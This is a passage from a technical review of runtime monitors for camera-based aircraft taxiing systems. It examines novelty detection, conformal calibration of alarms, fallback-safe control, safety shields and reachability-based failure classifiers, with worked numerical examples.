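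The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement and may be too high for unfamiliar conditions. Asaadi and colleagues chose a model that gives every range the same probability when its inputs are unlike the data used to build it. Seven of the nine ranges lie within 2 m of the centreline, so the other two would get 22% of the probability (2/9). That is below the threshold, so the aircraft would carry on even though the model had no information about its position.

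The researchers tested the model in simulated conditions new to both the model and the perception network. The first three rows of the table are for a network trained on clear and overcast afternoons, and the last two rows are for a network trained on clear mornings and afternoons.

| Test conditions | Violations detected by the network alone | Violations detected by the model | Safe positions rejected by the network alone | Safe positions rejected by the model |
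|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

A violation here means the aircraft was at least 2 m off the line. Under cloud at 12:15, the network alone missed almost every violation, while the model caught 99% of them but also rejected a fifth of the safe positions. The last row is more worrying for a novelty monitor because its network missed 80% of the violations on a clear late morning, which is close to the conditions in the network's training data.

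The results are strong evidence that the additional information helped, but they don't show how much the novelty input contributed. The model also had a second position estimate from the decision trees and a record of earlier positions, either of which could explain the improvement.

### Rules derived from simulated failures

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), a group from NASA, its contractor KBR and Boeing searched for failures in a simulator and then wrote rules to keep the aircraft away from them. They chose the starting positions and conditions for the simulated runs with SYSAI, a statistical tool that concentrates on the boundary between success and failure. A second program, R2U2, checks the rules during taxiing, typically once or ten times per second.

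Their limits were much looser than Boeing's 1.5 m. In clear weather at 9 a.m., from a range of starting positions and headings, almost no runs stayed within 30 feet (9 m) of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet (12 m) and all stayed within 50 feet (15 m). With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Darker images caused the failures in the early morning, and the aircraft's shadow probably caused those in the afternoon.

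Many of the rules concern how long a condition lasts. One raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10° persists for about ten seconds. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10° away from the line moves almost 9 m sideways in that time, so the rule could not enforce Boeing's limit. Another rule allows heading estimates outside ±10° for up to two seconds, so that a single bad frame does not raise an alarm.

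*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) lists 28 such rules. Some are simple novelty monitors. One allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., and others limit the brightness and fuzziness of the image. The clock rule is easy to verify but crude, since performance in the paper's tests already fell after 2 p.m. The list also requires the network to operate within its trained domain, but includes no formula for checking this.

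The rule for dirt on the camera lens handles harmless novelty better than most novelty scores do. SYSAI placed a dark patch at different points in the image and mapped how well the aircraft taxied with the patch at each point. The patch made no difference in many places, but it could cause failure near the horizon and close to the front wheel. During taxiing, a conventional program locates any obstruction and compares its position with this map, and R2U2 raises an alarm only if the obstruction persists in a risky area. The map shows the effect on the aircraft's path, whereas the relevance maps described earlier show only the effect on the network's output. But engineers have to simulate each kind of fault in advance, and each run takes about three minutes.

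The alarm need not stop the aircraft either. He and Schumann had two networks, one of which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. If dirt appears where it would disrupt the better network, the system switches to the other one.

The rules on position have a serious weakness because R2U2 checks the CTE and HE that the network itself outputs. In the earlier example of a constant 2 m bias, the aircraft settles 2 m off the centreline while the network's estimate is zero, so the estimate passes every rule about its size. The 2024 design adds GPS signals but does not treat them as verified. Both papers report the simulated failures behind the rules, but not how often the finished monitor prevented a failure or raised a false alarm.

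### With and without a trusted position

Even if the aircraft has a trusted position estimate, a novelty score can give an earlier warning. Under the steering law used earlier, a constant 2 m bias takes the aircraft 1 m off the line in about six seconds and past 1.5 m in about nine. A position monitor accurate to half a metre would have to intervene at 1 m, leaving about three seconds before the aircraft passes 1.5 m. A novelty monitor could respond to the first unfamiliar image, before the aircraft starts to drift. Because such an alarm may be false, SLOW would be a more suitable response than HALT.

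Novelty becomes more important if GPS fails, but it can't replace a position measurement. The vision monitor would then be the main check, but darkness, fog or a runway crossing can hide the centreline from both it and the network. In those conditions only the inertial monitor would remain. In the example above, it was accurate to 1.5 m for about 17 seconds, which is long enough to stop an aircraft from 5 m/s but not to supervise a ten-minute taxi. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a coverage rule for such gaps. For every condition in which the complex function operates, engineers must either provide a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that keeps the aircraft safe, or forbid operation in that condition.

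Stopping on an alarm is also not always safe. Paul and colleagues designed a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway just after landing, using three cameras on the nose and wings. Each camera has its own network and a filter that blocks unfamiliar images, and a blocked image produces no position estimate. They classify the loss of all three estimates as catastrophic, as they do wrong steering. A sudden change in light could affect all three cameras together, so false alarms from the filters could remove all three estimates at once, which having three cameras was meant to prevent.

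Their design also signals a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. Like the ensembles described earlier, this check would miss an error that all three networks share.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the conditions for which engineers claim a system is safe from the smaller set that the network has learned to handle. Within that smaller set there are gaps where the network is wrong because of how it was built or trained. These distinctions are useful for dividing the work between monitors. Rules about hours and runways can detect when an aircraft leaves the approved conditions, and a novelty score can detect conditions missing from the training data. Neither is likely to reveal the gaps, so the taxiing aircraft also needs an independent position estimate to catch those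 errors.

Hodge and colleagues also recommend setting measurable requirements for a novelty monitor at the start, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Cofer's presentation, the R2U2 rules and the requirements that Paul and colleagues list for the landing system set no such rates for novelty detection.

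## Calibrating the alarm to an error bound and braking to a stop

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) limited how many faults their novelty monitor may miss, which the taxiing systems in the previous section did not do. They chose the largest estimation error their controller could tolerate and calibrated the alarm on recorded cases in which the network had exceeded that error. Their controller also kept a plan for stopping the aircraft ready at all times. Unlike the lane-departure studies, their test let the alarm brake the vehicle.

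### The errors the controller tolerates

The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centreline while taxiing at about 5 m/s. Sinha and colleagues counted an estimate as reliable if the CTE was wrong by at most 1.3 m and the HE by at most 7°. They called any larger error a perception fault.

Engineers can choose these limits. Wider limits cause fewer faults, so the aircraft stops less often, but the controller must allow for more possible true positions and drive more cautiously.

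The limits are loose by Boeing's standard. Under the steering law used earlier in this report, constant errors of 1.3 m and 7° in the same direction would make the aircraft settle about 5.5 m off the centreline, just inside the 6 m limit but far outside Boeing's 1.5 m. Sinha and colleagues used a different controller, so this figure is only a guide. Still, an estimate that counted as reliable in their study could have let the aircraft stray further than Boeing allows.

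When the camera network fails, the aircraft can still measure its speed with internal sensors, which Sinha and colleagues assume are always accurate. Knowing the speed is not enough to follow a centreline, but it is enough to brake to a standstill, and a stopped aircraft stays where it is whatever the network outputs. They use the term "recovery set" for a set of safe states in which the vehicle can remain without the camera. For taxiing, this set contains every stopped position within 6 m of the centreline.

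### Keeping a stopping plan ready

Braking does not always end in the recovery set. Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is 3 m off the centreline and pointing 5° away from it. With the largest tolerated errors, the aircraft could be 4.3 m off and pointing 12° away. If it then brakes in a straight line from 5 m/s, at the 1 m/s² used in the earlier example, it drifts another 2.6 m sideways and passes the 6 m limit. At half the speed, it would stop about 5 m off the centreline. The controller therefore has to slow down or steer back before an alarm, while the estimates are still reliable.

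Sinha and colleagues used model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first command and then plans again from the next estimate. Their version, Fallback-Safe MPC, computes two five-second plans every second. The nominal plan follows the centreline using the network's estimates. The fallback plan brings the aircraft to a stop without using the camera. It must keep the aircraft on the runway for every true position and heading consistent with the tolerated errors, and end in the recovery set.

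Both plans must begin with the same command. Suppose the controller carries out this command at second 10 and the monitor raises an alarm at second 11. The aircraft has already completed the first step of the fallback plan from second 10, so it continues with the second step and ignores the suspect image. An alarm on the first faulty image is therefore still in time.

If there is no alarm, the controller needs a new fallback plan at second 11. In theory one always exists, because the controller can finish the old plan and then stay stopped. A fallback plan at the start of the run therefore guarantees one at every later step, as long as no fault goes undetected. In practice, the estimated position can fall outside the recovery set when the true position is inside it. This may leave the controller without a valid new plan, in which case the aircraft carries out the old plan. For nonlinear motion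 such as an aircraft's, the paper proposes checking a random sample of possible errors instead of all of them, which makes the guarantee approximate.

An experiment with a simulated drone showed the value of planning ahead. The drone had to cross a strip of ground on which it must not land, and its position estimates could fail on the way. One controller looked for a landing plan only after the failure, and the drone landed in the strip. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed the drone before the strip and let it cross only when there was a plan for landing on the far side. Both controllers had a perfect fault detector, so the experiment tested the planning and not the monitor.

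On a wide, straight runway, planning may matter much less. If the network estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the largest tolerated errors mean it could actually be 1.3 m off the line and pointing 7° away from it. Simple braking would then stop it about 2.8 m off the line, well within the limit. Sinha and colleagues did not compare their controller with simple braking in the taxiing test, so it is unclear how much the planning contributed there.

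### Setting the threshold from recorded faults

Fallback-Safe MPC limits missed faults by comparing each new score with scores from faults, whereas the conformal monitors described earlier limit false alarms by comparing it with scores from familiar images.

Engineers first record runs under the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, using a trusted source for its true position. For each run, a program finds the first image on which the estimation error exceeds the limits and stores that image's novelty score. For example, if six successive images score 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9, and the error first exceeds the limits on the fourth, the program stores 3. It stores nothing for runs in which the error stays within the limits.

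During operation, the monitor computes

q = (number of stored scores above the new score + 1) / (|A| + 1)

where A is the set of stored scores and |A| is their number. It raises an alarm if q ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is a tolerance that the engineers choose. A high new score has few stored scores above it, so q is small and the alarm goes off. If the new score equals a stored one, the program breaks the tie at random.

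If a new run resembles the recorded ones, the score at its first fault is equally likely to take any rank among the stored scores. Sinha and colleagues use this to prove that

P(miss | fault) ≤ δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV

where a miss means that the monitor has raised no alarm by the first fault. The second term covers rounding, because a rank has to be a whole number. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the two distributions describe the aircraft's state, the estimate and the score at the first fault, one for the recorded runs and one for operation.

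Suppose the engineers have recorded 79 faults and choose δ = 0.1. The monitor raises an alarm if q ≤ 0.9, which means that at most 71 stored scores lie above the new one and at least eight lie below it. The threshold is therefore the eighth-lowest fault score. If conditions have not changed, the probability of missing a new fault is at most 0.1 + 1/80, or 11.25%. The actual probability is 10%, because a new fault is missed only if its score takes one of the lowest eight of 80 equally likely ranks.

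The bound applies only to runs in which a fault occurs. If a third of all runs have a fault, the monitor misses the first fault in at most 3.75% of all runs. Like the earlier conformal guarantee, the bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 79 faults, the true miss rate for a given set has a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points around 10%, so a rate of 13% would not be unusual.

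A stricter limit requires more recorded faults. Engineers need at least 10 faults to keep the first two terms of the bound within 10%, at least 20 for 5%, and at least 100 for 1%. With fewer, the rule raises an alarm on every image.

### Why only the first fault matters

Successive camera images are similar, which undermines most guarantees about a stream of scores. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by using only one image from each run. Before the first fault, all errors are within limits the controller can handle. After a timely alarm, the aircraft stops without using the network again, so later faults cannot affect it. The guarantee therefore requires the runs to be independent, but not the images within a run.

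One step of the published proof is doubtful, although the result holds. The proof assumes that in runs with no alarm before the first fault, the fault scores have the same distribution as the recorded ones. But runs without an earlier alarm are more likely to have low scores. The bound doesn't need this assumption, because a miss happens only if the monitor raises no alarm at the first fault, and the ranking argument already limits how often that happens across all runs with a fault.

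The novelty score may depend on all the images so far, so engineers could calibrate a running total such as CUSUM in the same way. This would work badly for sudden faults. A total that takes twelve images to build up is still low when the fault begins, so the stored scores would be low, and the threshold set from them would cause many false alarms.

### What the bound leaves to the score

The miss bound holds even if the novelty score is unrelated to the estimation error. Calibration makes a monitor with a poor score raise more alarms, and a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would never miss a fault. With an unrelated score, ordinary images score like faulty ones, so about 1 − δ of them exceed the threshold. If δ = 0.1, about nine out of ten ordinary images would raise an alarm, and the aircraft would stop almost at once.

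Even a fairly good score can be unusable. Suppose the scores of ordinary and faulty images follow bell curves of equal width, with the threshold set to miss 10% of faults. The table shows how the result depends on the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations. The last column assumes one image per second and an aircraft that keeps rolling after an alarm.

| Gap between averages | AUROC | Ordinary images above threshold | False alarms in a ten-minute taxi |
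|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 90% | 540 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 24% | 142 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4.3% | 26 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.33% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.01% | 0.06 |

An AUROC of 0.92 would look strong in most of the studies described so far, but here it would stop the aircraft within seconds.

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) makes the opposite choice, calibrating to limit false alarms with no guarantee about misses. It describes a car that drives among pedestrians and switches to a more cautious controller when an ensemble's predictions of their movements disagree. Engineers could in principle calculate both thresholds, using runs with faults to limit misses and runs without faults to limit false alarms. If the threshold for misses is the higher of the two, any value between them satisfies both limits. Otherwise, the score is too weak for the task,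 and the engineers learn this before the aircraft operates.

The bound also applies to all faults together, not to each kind separately. Suppose seven of the 79 recorded faults came from a camera knocked sideways, which hardly raises an autoencoder's score. Their scores would be the seven lowest, all below the threshold. The monitor could then miss every fault of this kind and still meet its overall limit. With eight such faults, the threshold would drop to the score of an ordinary image, and the aircraft would keep stopping when nothing was wrong.

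### The taxiing test in X-Plane

Sinha and colleagues trained a perception network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. It was a plain network with four layers and 256 hidden units per layer, and took greyscale images of 256 × 128 pixels as input. They found that convolutional networks did little better on the training data. They also trained an autoencoder on the same clear-morning data and used its reconstruction error as the novelty score.

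Each run began in clear weather. In a third of the runs, chosen at random, conditions began to worsen after 13 to 19 seconds and reached full severity five seconds later. The seven kinds of change were darkness, motion blur, image noise, rain, rain with motion blur, snow on the tarmac, and falling snow with snow on the tarmac. Severity ranged from a slight difference to almost no visibility. In a separate demonstration without the fallback, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs after heavy rain began.

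The researchers recorded 100 calibration runs. A perfect monitor with access to the true position stopped the aircraft at the first fault, so collecting the data required no runway departures. They then tested the calibrated monitor on 900 new runs with weather drawn the same way.

The share of faults missed stayed below the bound at every tolerance tested. At a tolerance of 5%, including the rounding term, the monitor almost never stopped the aircraft in a run without a fault. At 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In over 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway.

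This is the strongest evidence so far that a novelty alarm can keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway. The low false-alarm rate is especially informative because the bound on misses does not guarantee it. Only about 33 of the 100 calibration runs had bad weather, so there were probably at most about 33 recorded faults. With that number, a 5% tolerance sets the threshold at the lowest recorded fault score. Almost no fault-free run scored that high, so the autoencoder separated the two groups very well.

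The mix of runs made a low false-alarm rate easier to achieve. About 600 of the test runs had clear weather throughout, which the autoencoder had been trained on. The hard cases for a novelty monitor are runs with light rain or snow in which the network still works. If there were 20 such runs and the monitor raised an alarm in all of them, the false-alarm rate would still be about 3%. A separate rate for bad-weather runs without a fault would show whether the score responded to the error or only to the weather.

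At a 10% tolerance, the monitor may not have caught every fault in time, even though the aircraft never left the runway. The guarantee counts an alarm one second after the first fault as a miss, but an aircraft near the centreline takes several seconds to leave a runway with 6 m on each side. The weather kept worsening for five seconds, so the score probably kept rising too, and a late alarm could still have stopped the aircraft.

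Almost 20% of the stops may have been unnecessary, since the aircraft would have stayed on the runway without them. Some of these presumably followed a real fault that was too brief or too small to cause a departure. Such stops would still block the runway, although they would not count as false alarms. Sinha and colleagues attribute the unnecessary stops to the imperfect score and suggest tuning future monitors to detect only the errors that lead to a failure.

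### Weather that the calibration runs lacked

The calibration and test runs used the same seven kinds of weather in the same proportions, so the TV term was meant to be zero. Sinha and colleagues say the term cannot be bounded tightly for new conditions without further assumptions. Suppose 15% of the faults in operation come from low sun, which never appeared in calibration, and look nothing like the recorded faults. The TV term is then 15%, and the bound in the example with 79 faults rises from 11.25% to 26.25%.

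The monitor might still catch such faults, because the sun could raise the reconstruction error too, but the guarantee would not cover them. This weakens the usual argument for novelty monitors, which is that they need no examples of what might go wrong, because such examples were needed to set the threshold, though not to train the autoencoder.

Sinha and colleagues intend the method for cases in which engineers know roughly what will change, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe. A few trial runs could then replace a large new training set. On a real aircraft, these runs would require bad weather, an accurate position measurement and a pilot or automatic system ready to brake at the first fault. They contrast their 100 runs with the 40,000 training images, but each run contains many images, of which the calibration uses at most one.

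Calibrating the alarm also does not improve the network, so an aircraft that stops safely whenever it rains still cannot taxi in the rain. Engineers could use the recorded runs to retrain the network, since more varied images helped in the study by Fremont and colleagues. But retraining changes the network's errors, so they would have to record new runs to recalibrate the alarm.

### Driving on after an alarm

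Fallback-Safe MPC has no procedure for resuming normal driving after an alarm. The aircraft stays stopped even if a cloud caused the alarm and has since passed. Resuming would also require a new guarantee, because the calibration covers only the first fault of a run, and faults after a restart may look different.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) added a second decision after the alarm. A fast monitor compares a description of the current scene with descriptions from normal operation. If the scene is unusual, a language model decides whether the vehicle should carry on or switch to one of several fallbacks. Meanwhile, the controller keeps all the fallbacks possible, which usually slows the vehicle down.

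They tested the planning in 500 simulated drone scenarios, allowing up to 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer. In every scenario, the drone reached the landing area the model had chosen. It did so in only 23% of scenarios with Fallback-Safe MPC, which does not account for the delay, and in 15% with a controller that planned only after the danger was detected.

The language model's judgement was less reliable than the planning. In a test with written descriptions of scenes around an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. Newer models would probably do better. But a step-by-step answer took 19 seconds on average in the researchers' timing test, and a taxiing aircraft would cover about 95 m in that time. The fast monitor's threshold was the 95th percentile of normal scores, which gave no bound on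 missed anomalies.

This approach suits dangers that a description can capture, such as a fire on the landing site, better than it suits TaxiNet's faults. A description such as "wet runway, light rain" does not show whether the CTE estimate is wrong by 2 m, so a language model could classify the scene as harmless and let the aircraft continue on a wrong estimate. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) extends this work by also generating possible fallbacks.

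### Calibrating on failures of the vehicle

Engineers can apply the same ranking to vehicle failures instead of estimation errors. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, did this for test pilots, who must abort a manoeuvre before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre with uncertain aircraft properties until they had 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. They calibrated the alarm on measurements from 0.25 seconds before each failure, so the guarantee includes the warning time.

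The monitor predicted the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and checked whether the predicted state was closer to past unsafe examples or to safe ones. Across ten calibration sets, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. But simply predicting the sideways acceleration gave fewer false alarms than measuring similarity to past examples. The taxiing equivalent would be to predict the CTE, which requires a position estimate that does not depend on the network being monitored.

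In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a learned model predicts whether a robot's next movements will spill a bottle, and a fallback controller takes over if the predicted risk is too high. The researchers calibrated the risk threshold on movements that had caused spills, which limits the probability of accepting another such movement.

### Allowing only actions that are safe for every likely position

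Stopping is a drastic response if the aircraft could avoid danger by steering differently. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* describes a program, called a shield, that blocks unsafe steering commands. The paper uses the simplified taxiing task mentioned earlier, in which the CTE and HE ranges give 15 possible states.

The perception network assigns a probability to each range. Conformal calibration turns these probabilities into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The set might contain one state for a clear image and six for a blurred one. The shield then allows a command (left, right or straight on) only if it is safe enough for every state in the set.

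For example, suppose the set contains two states, one far left of the centreline and pointing left, the other far right and pointing right. Only a right turn keeps the vehicle on the taxiway in the first state, and only a left turn does in the second, so the shield allows no command and the vehicle is stuck. It could then stop or call an operator, so being stuck works like an alarm. Unlike a novelty score, this alarm takes into account whether the uncertainty affects the steering. If both states called for a right turn, the vehicle would turn right.

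The researchers trained and calibrated the network on 5,500 images from a simulated Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. They recorded how often the network produced each set of states, then used a program called PRISM to calculate the probability of failing, getting stuck or succeeding over up to 30 steps. They did not measure failures by driving the robot. A failure meant leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

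The shield generally reduced failures compared with one that used only the network's single best estimate. When the sets contained the true state 95% of the time, the robot also succeeded more often. At 99% or 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that its success rate fell below its rate without calibration.

The calculation probably makes failures look rarer than they would be on a runway. It draws a new perception result at each step, based only on the true state, so a wrong result is often followed by a right one. A shadow or a knocked camera can cause the same error for many steps in a row.

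The shield also has no proven safety guarantee for a vehicle with imperfect perception. The 95% figure applies to images like those in the calibration set, but the shield changes how the vehicle moves and therefore which images it gets. The researchers suggest repeatedly collecting new calibration images with the shield switched on, but they did not test this. They did prove that, with perfect perception, if every allowed command carries a risk of at most λ and the vehicle never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, too weak to be useful.

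*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), by Scarbro and Mangal, who had both worked on the earlier shield, addresses the problem of changing images. The method estimates how often the network gives each answer for each true state. These frequencies do not change just because the vehicle visits some states more often. Since the data are limited, the method uses a range for each frequency instead of a single value. For example, if the network mistook 5 of 100 "left" images for "centre", a standard 95% confidence interval would run from 1.6% to 11.3%.

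The new shield also uses the vehicle's earlier commands and perception results. It calculates which probabilities for the current state are consistent with this history and the estimated ranges, and allows a command only if it is likely enough to be safe under all of those probabilities. A single wrong estimate therefore has less influence when it contradicts the preceding ones.

In tests on four tasks, including taxiing, Scarbro and Mangal's shields improved safety over earlier ones. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling has no guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. If fog raises the rate of mistaking "left" for "centre" from 5% to 40%, the ranges are wrong, and the shield could allow unsafe commands. A novelty monitor could detect the fog, but Scarbro and Mangal do not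 combine their shield with one.

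## Monitors trained on closed-loop failures instead of novelty

Sinha and colleagues calibrated their alarm on large estimation errors, but not every large error takes the aircraft off the runway. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) instead trained a classifier to predict from a single camera image whether the aircraft would leave the runway if TaxiNet kept steering.

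### Finding the states that lead off the runway

The training labels come from a backward reachable tube, here the set of all states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within eight seconds. A state consists of the aircraft's cross-track error, heading error and distance along the runway. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) had shown how to compute the tube for TaxiNet.

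The runway edge is 10 m from the centreline, so an aircraft in state x with a CTE of p has a margin of l(x) = 10 − |p| metres. The margin is negative once the aircraft is past the edge. The smallest margin over the next n time steps is

V(x, n) = min[l(x), V(x′, n − 1)]

where x′ is the state one step later and V(x, 0) = l(x). The tube contains every state for which V is zero or less. For example, an aircraft 9.6 m off the centreline has a margin of 0.4 m. If V is −0.1 for the next state, the aircraft will go 10 cm past the edge, so its current state is in the tube although it is still on the runway. The researchers solved a continuous-time version of this equation, called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman variational inequality.

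Finding x′ requires the steering command at x, which depends on the camera image, and no formula gives that image. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore computed the command at each point on a 101 × 101 × 101 grid of states, with CTEs up to 11 m on either side, headings up to 28° either way, and distances from 100 to 250 m along the runway. For each of the roughly one million states, the X-Plane simulator rendered an image, TaxiNet estimated the CTE and HE from it, and the usual steering law turned the estimates into a command.

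One image per state is enough, because the program takes V(x′, n − 1) from neighbouring grid points instead of simulating a new run. The analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. Simulating a run from every state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days.

### Runway markings, darkness and the wing camera

Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for an aircraft with perfect estimates. That tube was smaller, but it still contained some states because an aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards cannot always turn back in time. The additional states in TaxiNet's tube are those from which its estimation errors cause failure.

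One group of these failures came from a runway marking. About 110 m along the runway, the morning tube was unusually large on the right-hand side. In a run from there, TaxiNet mistook a strip marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft taxied correctly when the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and also at 9 p.m., when the marking was too dark to mislead the network. Brightening only the marking in the night image made the CTE estimate worse. A random search needed 145 simulated runs on average to find this failure once.

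In this case, a novelty monitor trained on daytime images would probably have raised an alarm at night, when the aircraft was safe, but not in the morning, when it was unsafe. Darkness did cause a failure when the aircraft started near the left edge, 190 m along the runway. The centreline was hard to see at night and the aircraft left the runway, whereas in the morning it taxied correctly.

The tube was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway from there. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) found similar tubes for clear and overcast mornings. They attribute this to TaxiNet shrinking each image first, which averages out most colour differences. For this version of the network, most alarms about cloud would therefore be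 false.

### Training a classifier on the failures

Gupta and colleagues computed 12 tubes, for three airports at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. under clear and overcast skies. For each tube, they picked 20,000 random states, rendered the images and labelled an image dangerous if its state was in the tube. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a standard image-recognition network, on the resulting 240,000 images in about an hour. They tested it at 5 p.m., a time missing from the training data, at the same three airports and two new ones. Recall is the share of dangerous images that the classifier flagged, and accuracy is the share of all images that it classified correctly.

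| Airport | Recall, clear | Recall, overcast | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, overcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 91.5% | 92.2% | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| Atlanta | 97.4% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Eielson, Alaska | 93.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Newark (new) | 96.3% | 94.2% | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| San Francisco (new) | 90.3% | 90.6% | 89.7% | 90.6% |

The classifier transferred very well to Newark and less well to San Francisco. If a quarter of the San Francisco images were dangerous, the figures imply that it raised false alarms on about one in ten safe images.

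These rates are not direct estimates of how often the alarm would sound during a taxi. The test states covered the full width of the runway and a wide range of headings, while a taxiing aircraft spends most of its time near the centreline. Some of the dangerous images were also easy to identify, because a program that only recognised a nearby runway edge would catch many of them. Gupta and colleagues do not report separate results for states where perfect estimates would have prevented failure, which are the ones that test whether the classifier recognises perception problems.

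The classifier learned more than the distance to the edge. It flagged images with misleading runway markings, which Chakraborty and Bansal had found only by inspecting failed runs. At one spot, it flagged the daytime image but correctly passed the night image, in which lights along the centreline helped TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position.

### Large errors without a failure and small errors with one

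Gupta and colleagues compared the tube with two other ways of labelling images. The first labelled an image dangerous if TaxiNet's estimation error was above a threshold. These labels matched the tube poorly. The aircraft stayed on the runway from one state with a large error but left it from another with a small error. Doubling the threshold did not remove the mismatch.

In closed loop, the effect of a perception error depends on the aircraft's position and the error's direction as well as its size. If the network always places the aircraft 4 m to the left of its true position, an aircraft that starts on the centreline settles 4 m to the right of it and stays on the runway. But with the same error, an aircraft that starts 9 m to the right and points 15° outwards turns back too slowly and crosses the edge in under two seconds. With correct estimates, it would have turned back about 15 cm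 before the edge. With a 4 m error in the opposite direction, it would have turned even sooner and got no further than 9.7 m from the centreline.

The error on a single image also doesn't account for what happens next. If a small error lets the aircraft drift to a place where a marking misleads the network, the first image is in the tube even though its error was harmless by itself.

*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) found a similar mismatch in a different task, where programs predict how other road users will move. The scenes with large prediction errors overlapped by only 35% with those in which the robot had high regret, meaning that it could have done much better in hindsight.

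For the second comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet and labelled an image dangerous if the networks' estimates disagreed. In one corner of the state space, the ensemble could not detect the danger because all five networks agreed on wrong estimates, and the aircraft left the runway. Near the middle of the state space, the networks disagreed but the aircraft was safe, probably because it had room on both sides to recover.

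Both comparisons are shown only as maps of the state space, with no recall or accuracy reported for either alternative. The researchers also trained a classifier on the error labels but reported only that it had the same problem. The tube puts the alternatives at a disadvantage because it includes states near the edge where the system fails even with perfect estimates. In those states, errors can be small and networks can agree without either method being wrong.

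The mismatch also depends on the 10 m limit. A steady 4 m error near the centreline is harmless under that limit but a clear failure under Boeing's 1.5 m limit. A tube computed for Boeing's limit would contain many more of the states with large errors, so the error labels would probably match the tube better.

The 2023 comparison did not include a novelty score. In the 2024 extension, Chakraborty and colleagues added SCOD, the weight-gradient score that had almost perfectly detected TaxiNet's errors in an earlier test. SCOD looked more promising than the other two methods but still matched the tube poorly, especially in the left half of the state space. Neither paper tested an autoencoder. The results are good evidence that error and uncertainty only partly predict runway departures, but weaker evidence about novelty scores in general.

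### How much error the loop can absorb

Engineers can also calculate, without using images, which errors the control loop tolerates. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured TaxiNet's errors on test images and chose limits for CTE and HE that covered a given share of them. They then computed the tube for the worst possible sequence of errors within those limits. In their model, an aircraft that started on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, was certain to stay within 10 m of it for 20 seconds as long as the limits covered no more than 99.68% of the observed errors.

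This gives engineers a principled way to define a perception fault, as an error outside the largest limits for which the aircraft is still safe. These limits apply to one starting state and depend on the steering law. An aircraft starting nearer the edge would tolerate only smaller errors. With the gains used so far, a steady heading error of 5° moves the aircraft about 3 m off the centreline, but doubling the heading gain would make that about 6 m. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, a high heading gain likewise let the aircraft drift off course while its estimates indicated that it was aligned. They also found safer gains that, unlike the original ones, tolerated limits covering 99.7% of the errors.

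### Slowing down after an alarm

Gupta and colleagues connected the classifier to a simple fallback that reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image, while TaxiNet kept steering. In one test case at Grant County, the share of states in the tube fell from 25.75% to 18.24%. If these are shares of the whole grid, about 9 percentage points of each are states in which the aircraft is already past the edge, where no fallback could help. Subtracting those points leaves a fall from about 17% to 9% of the grid.

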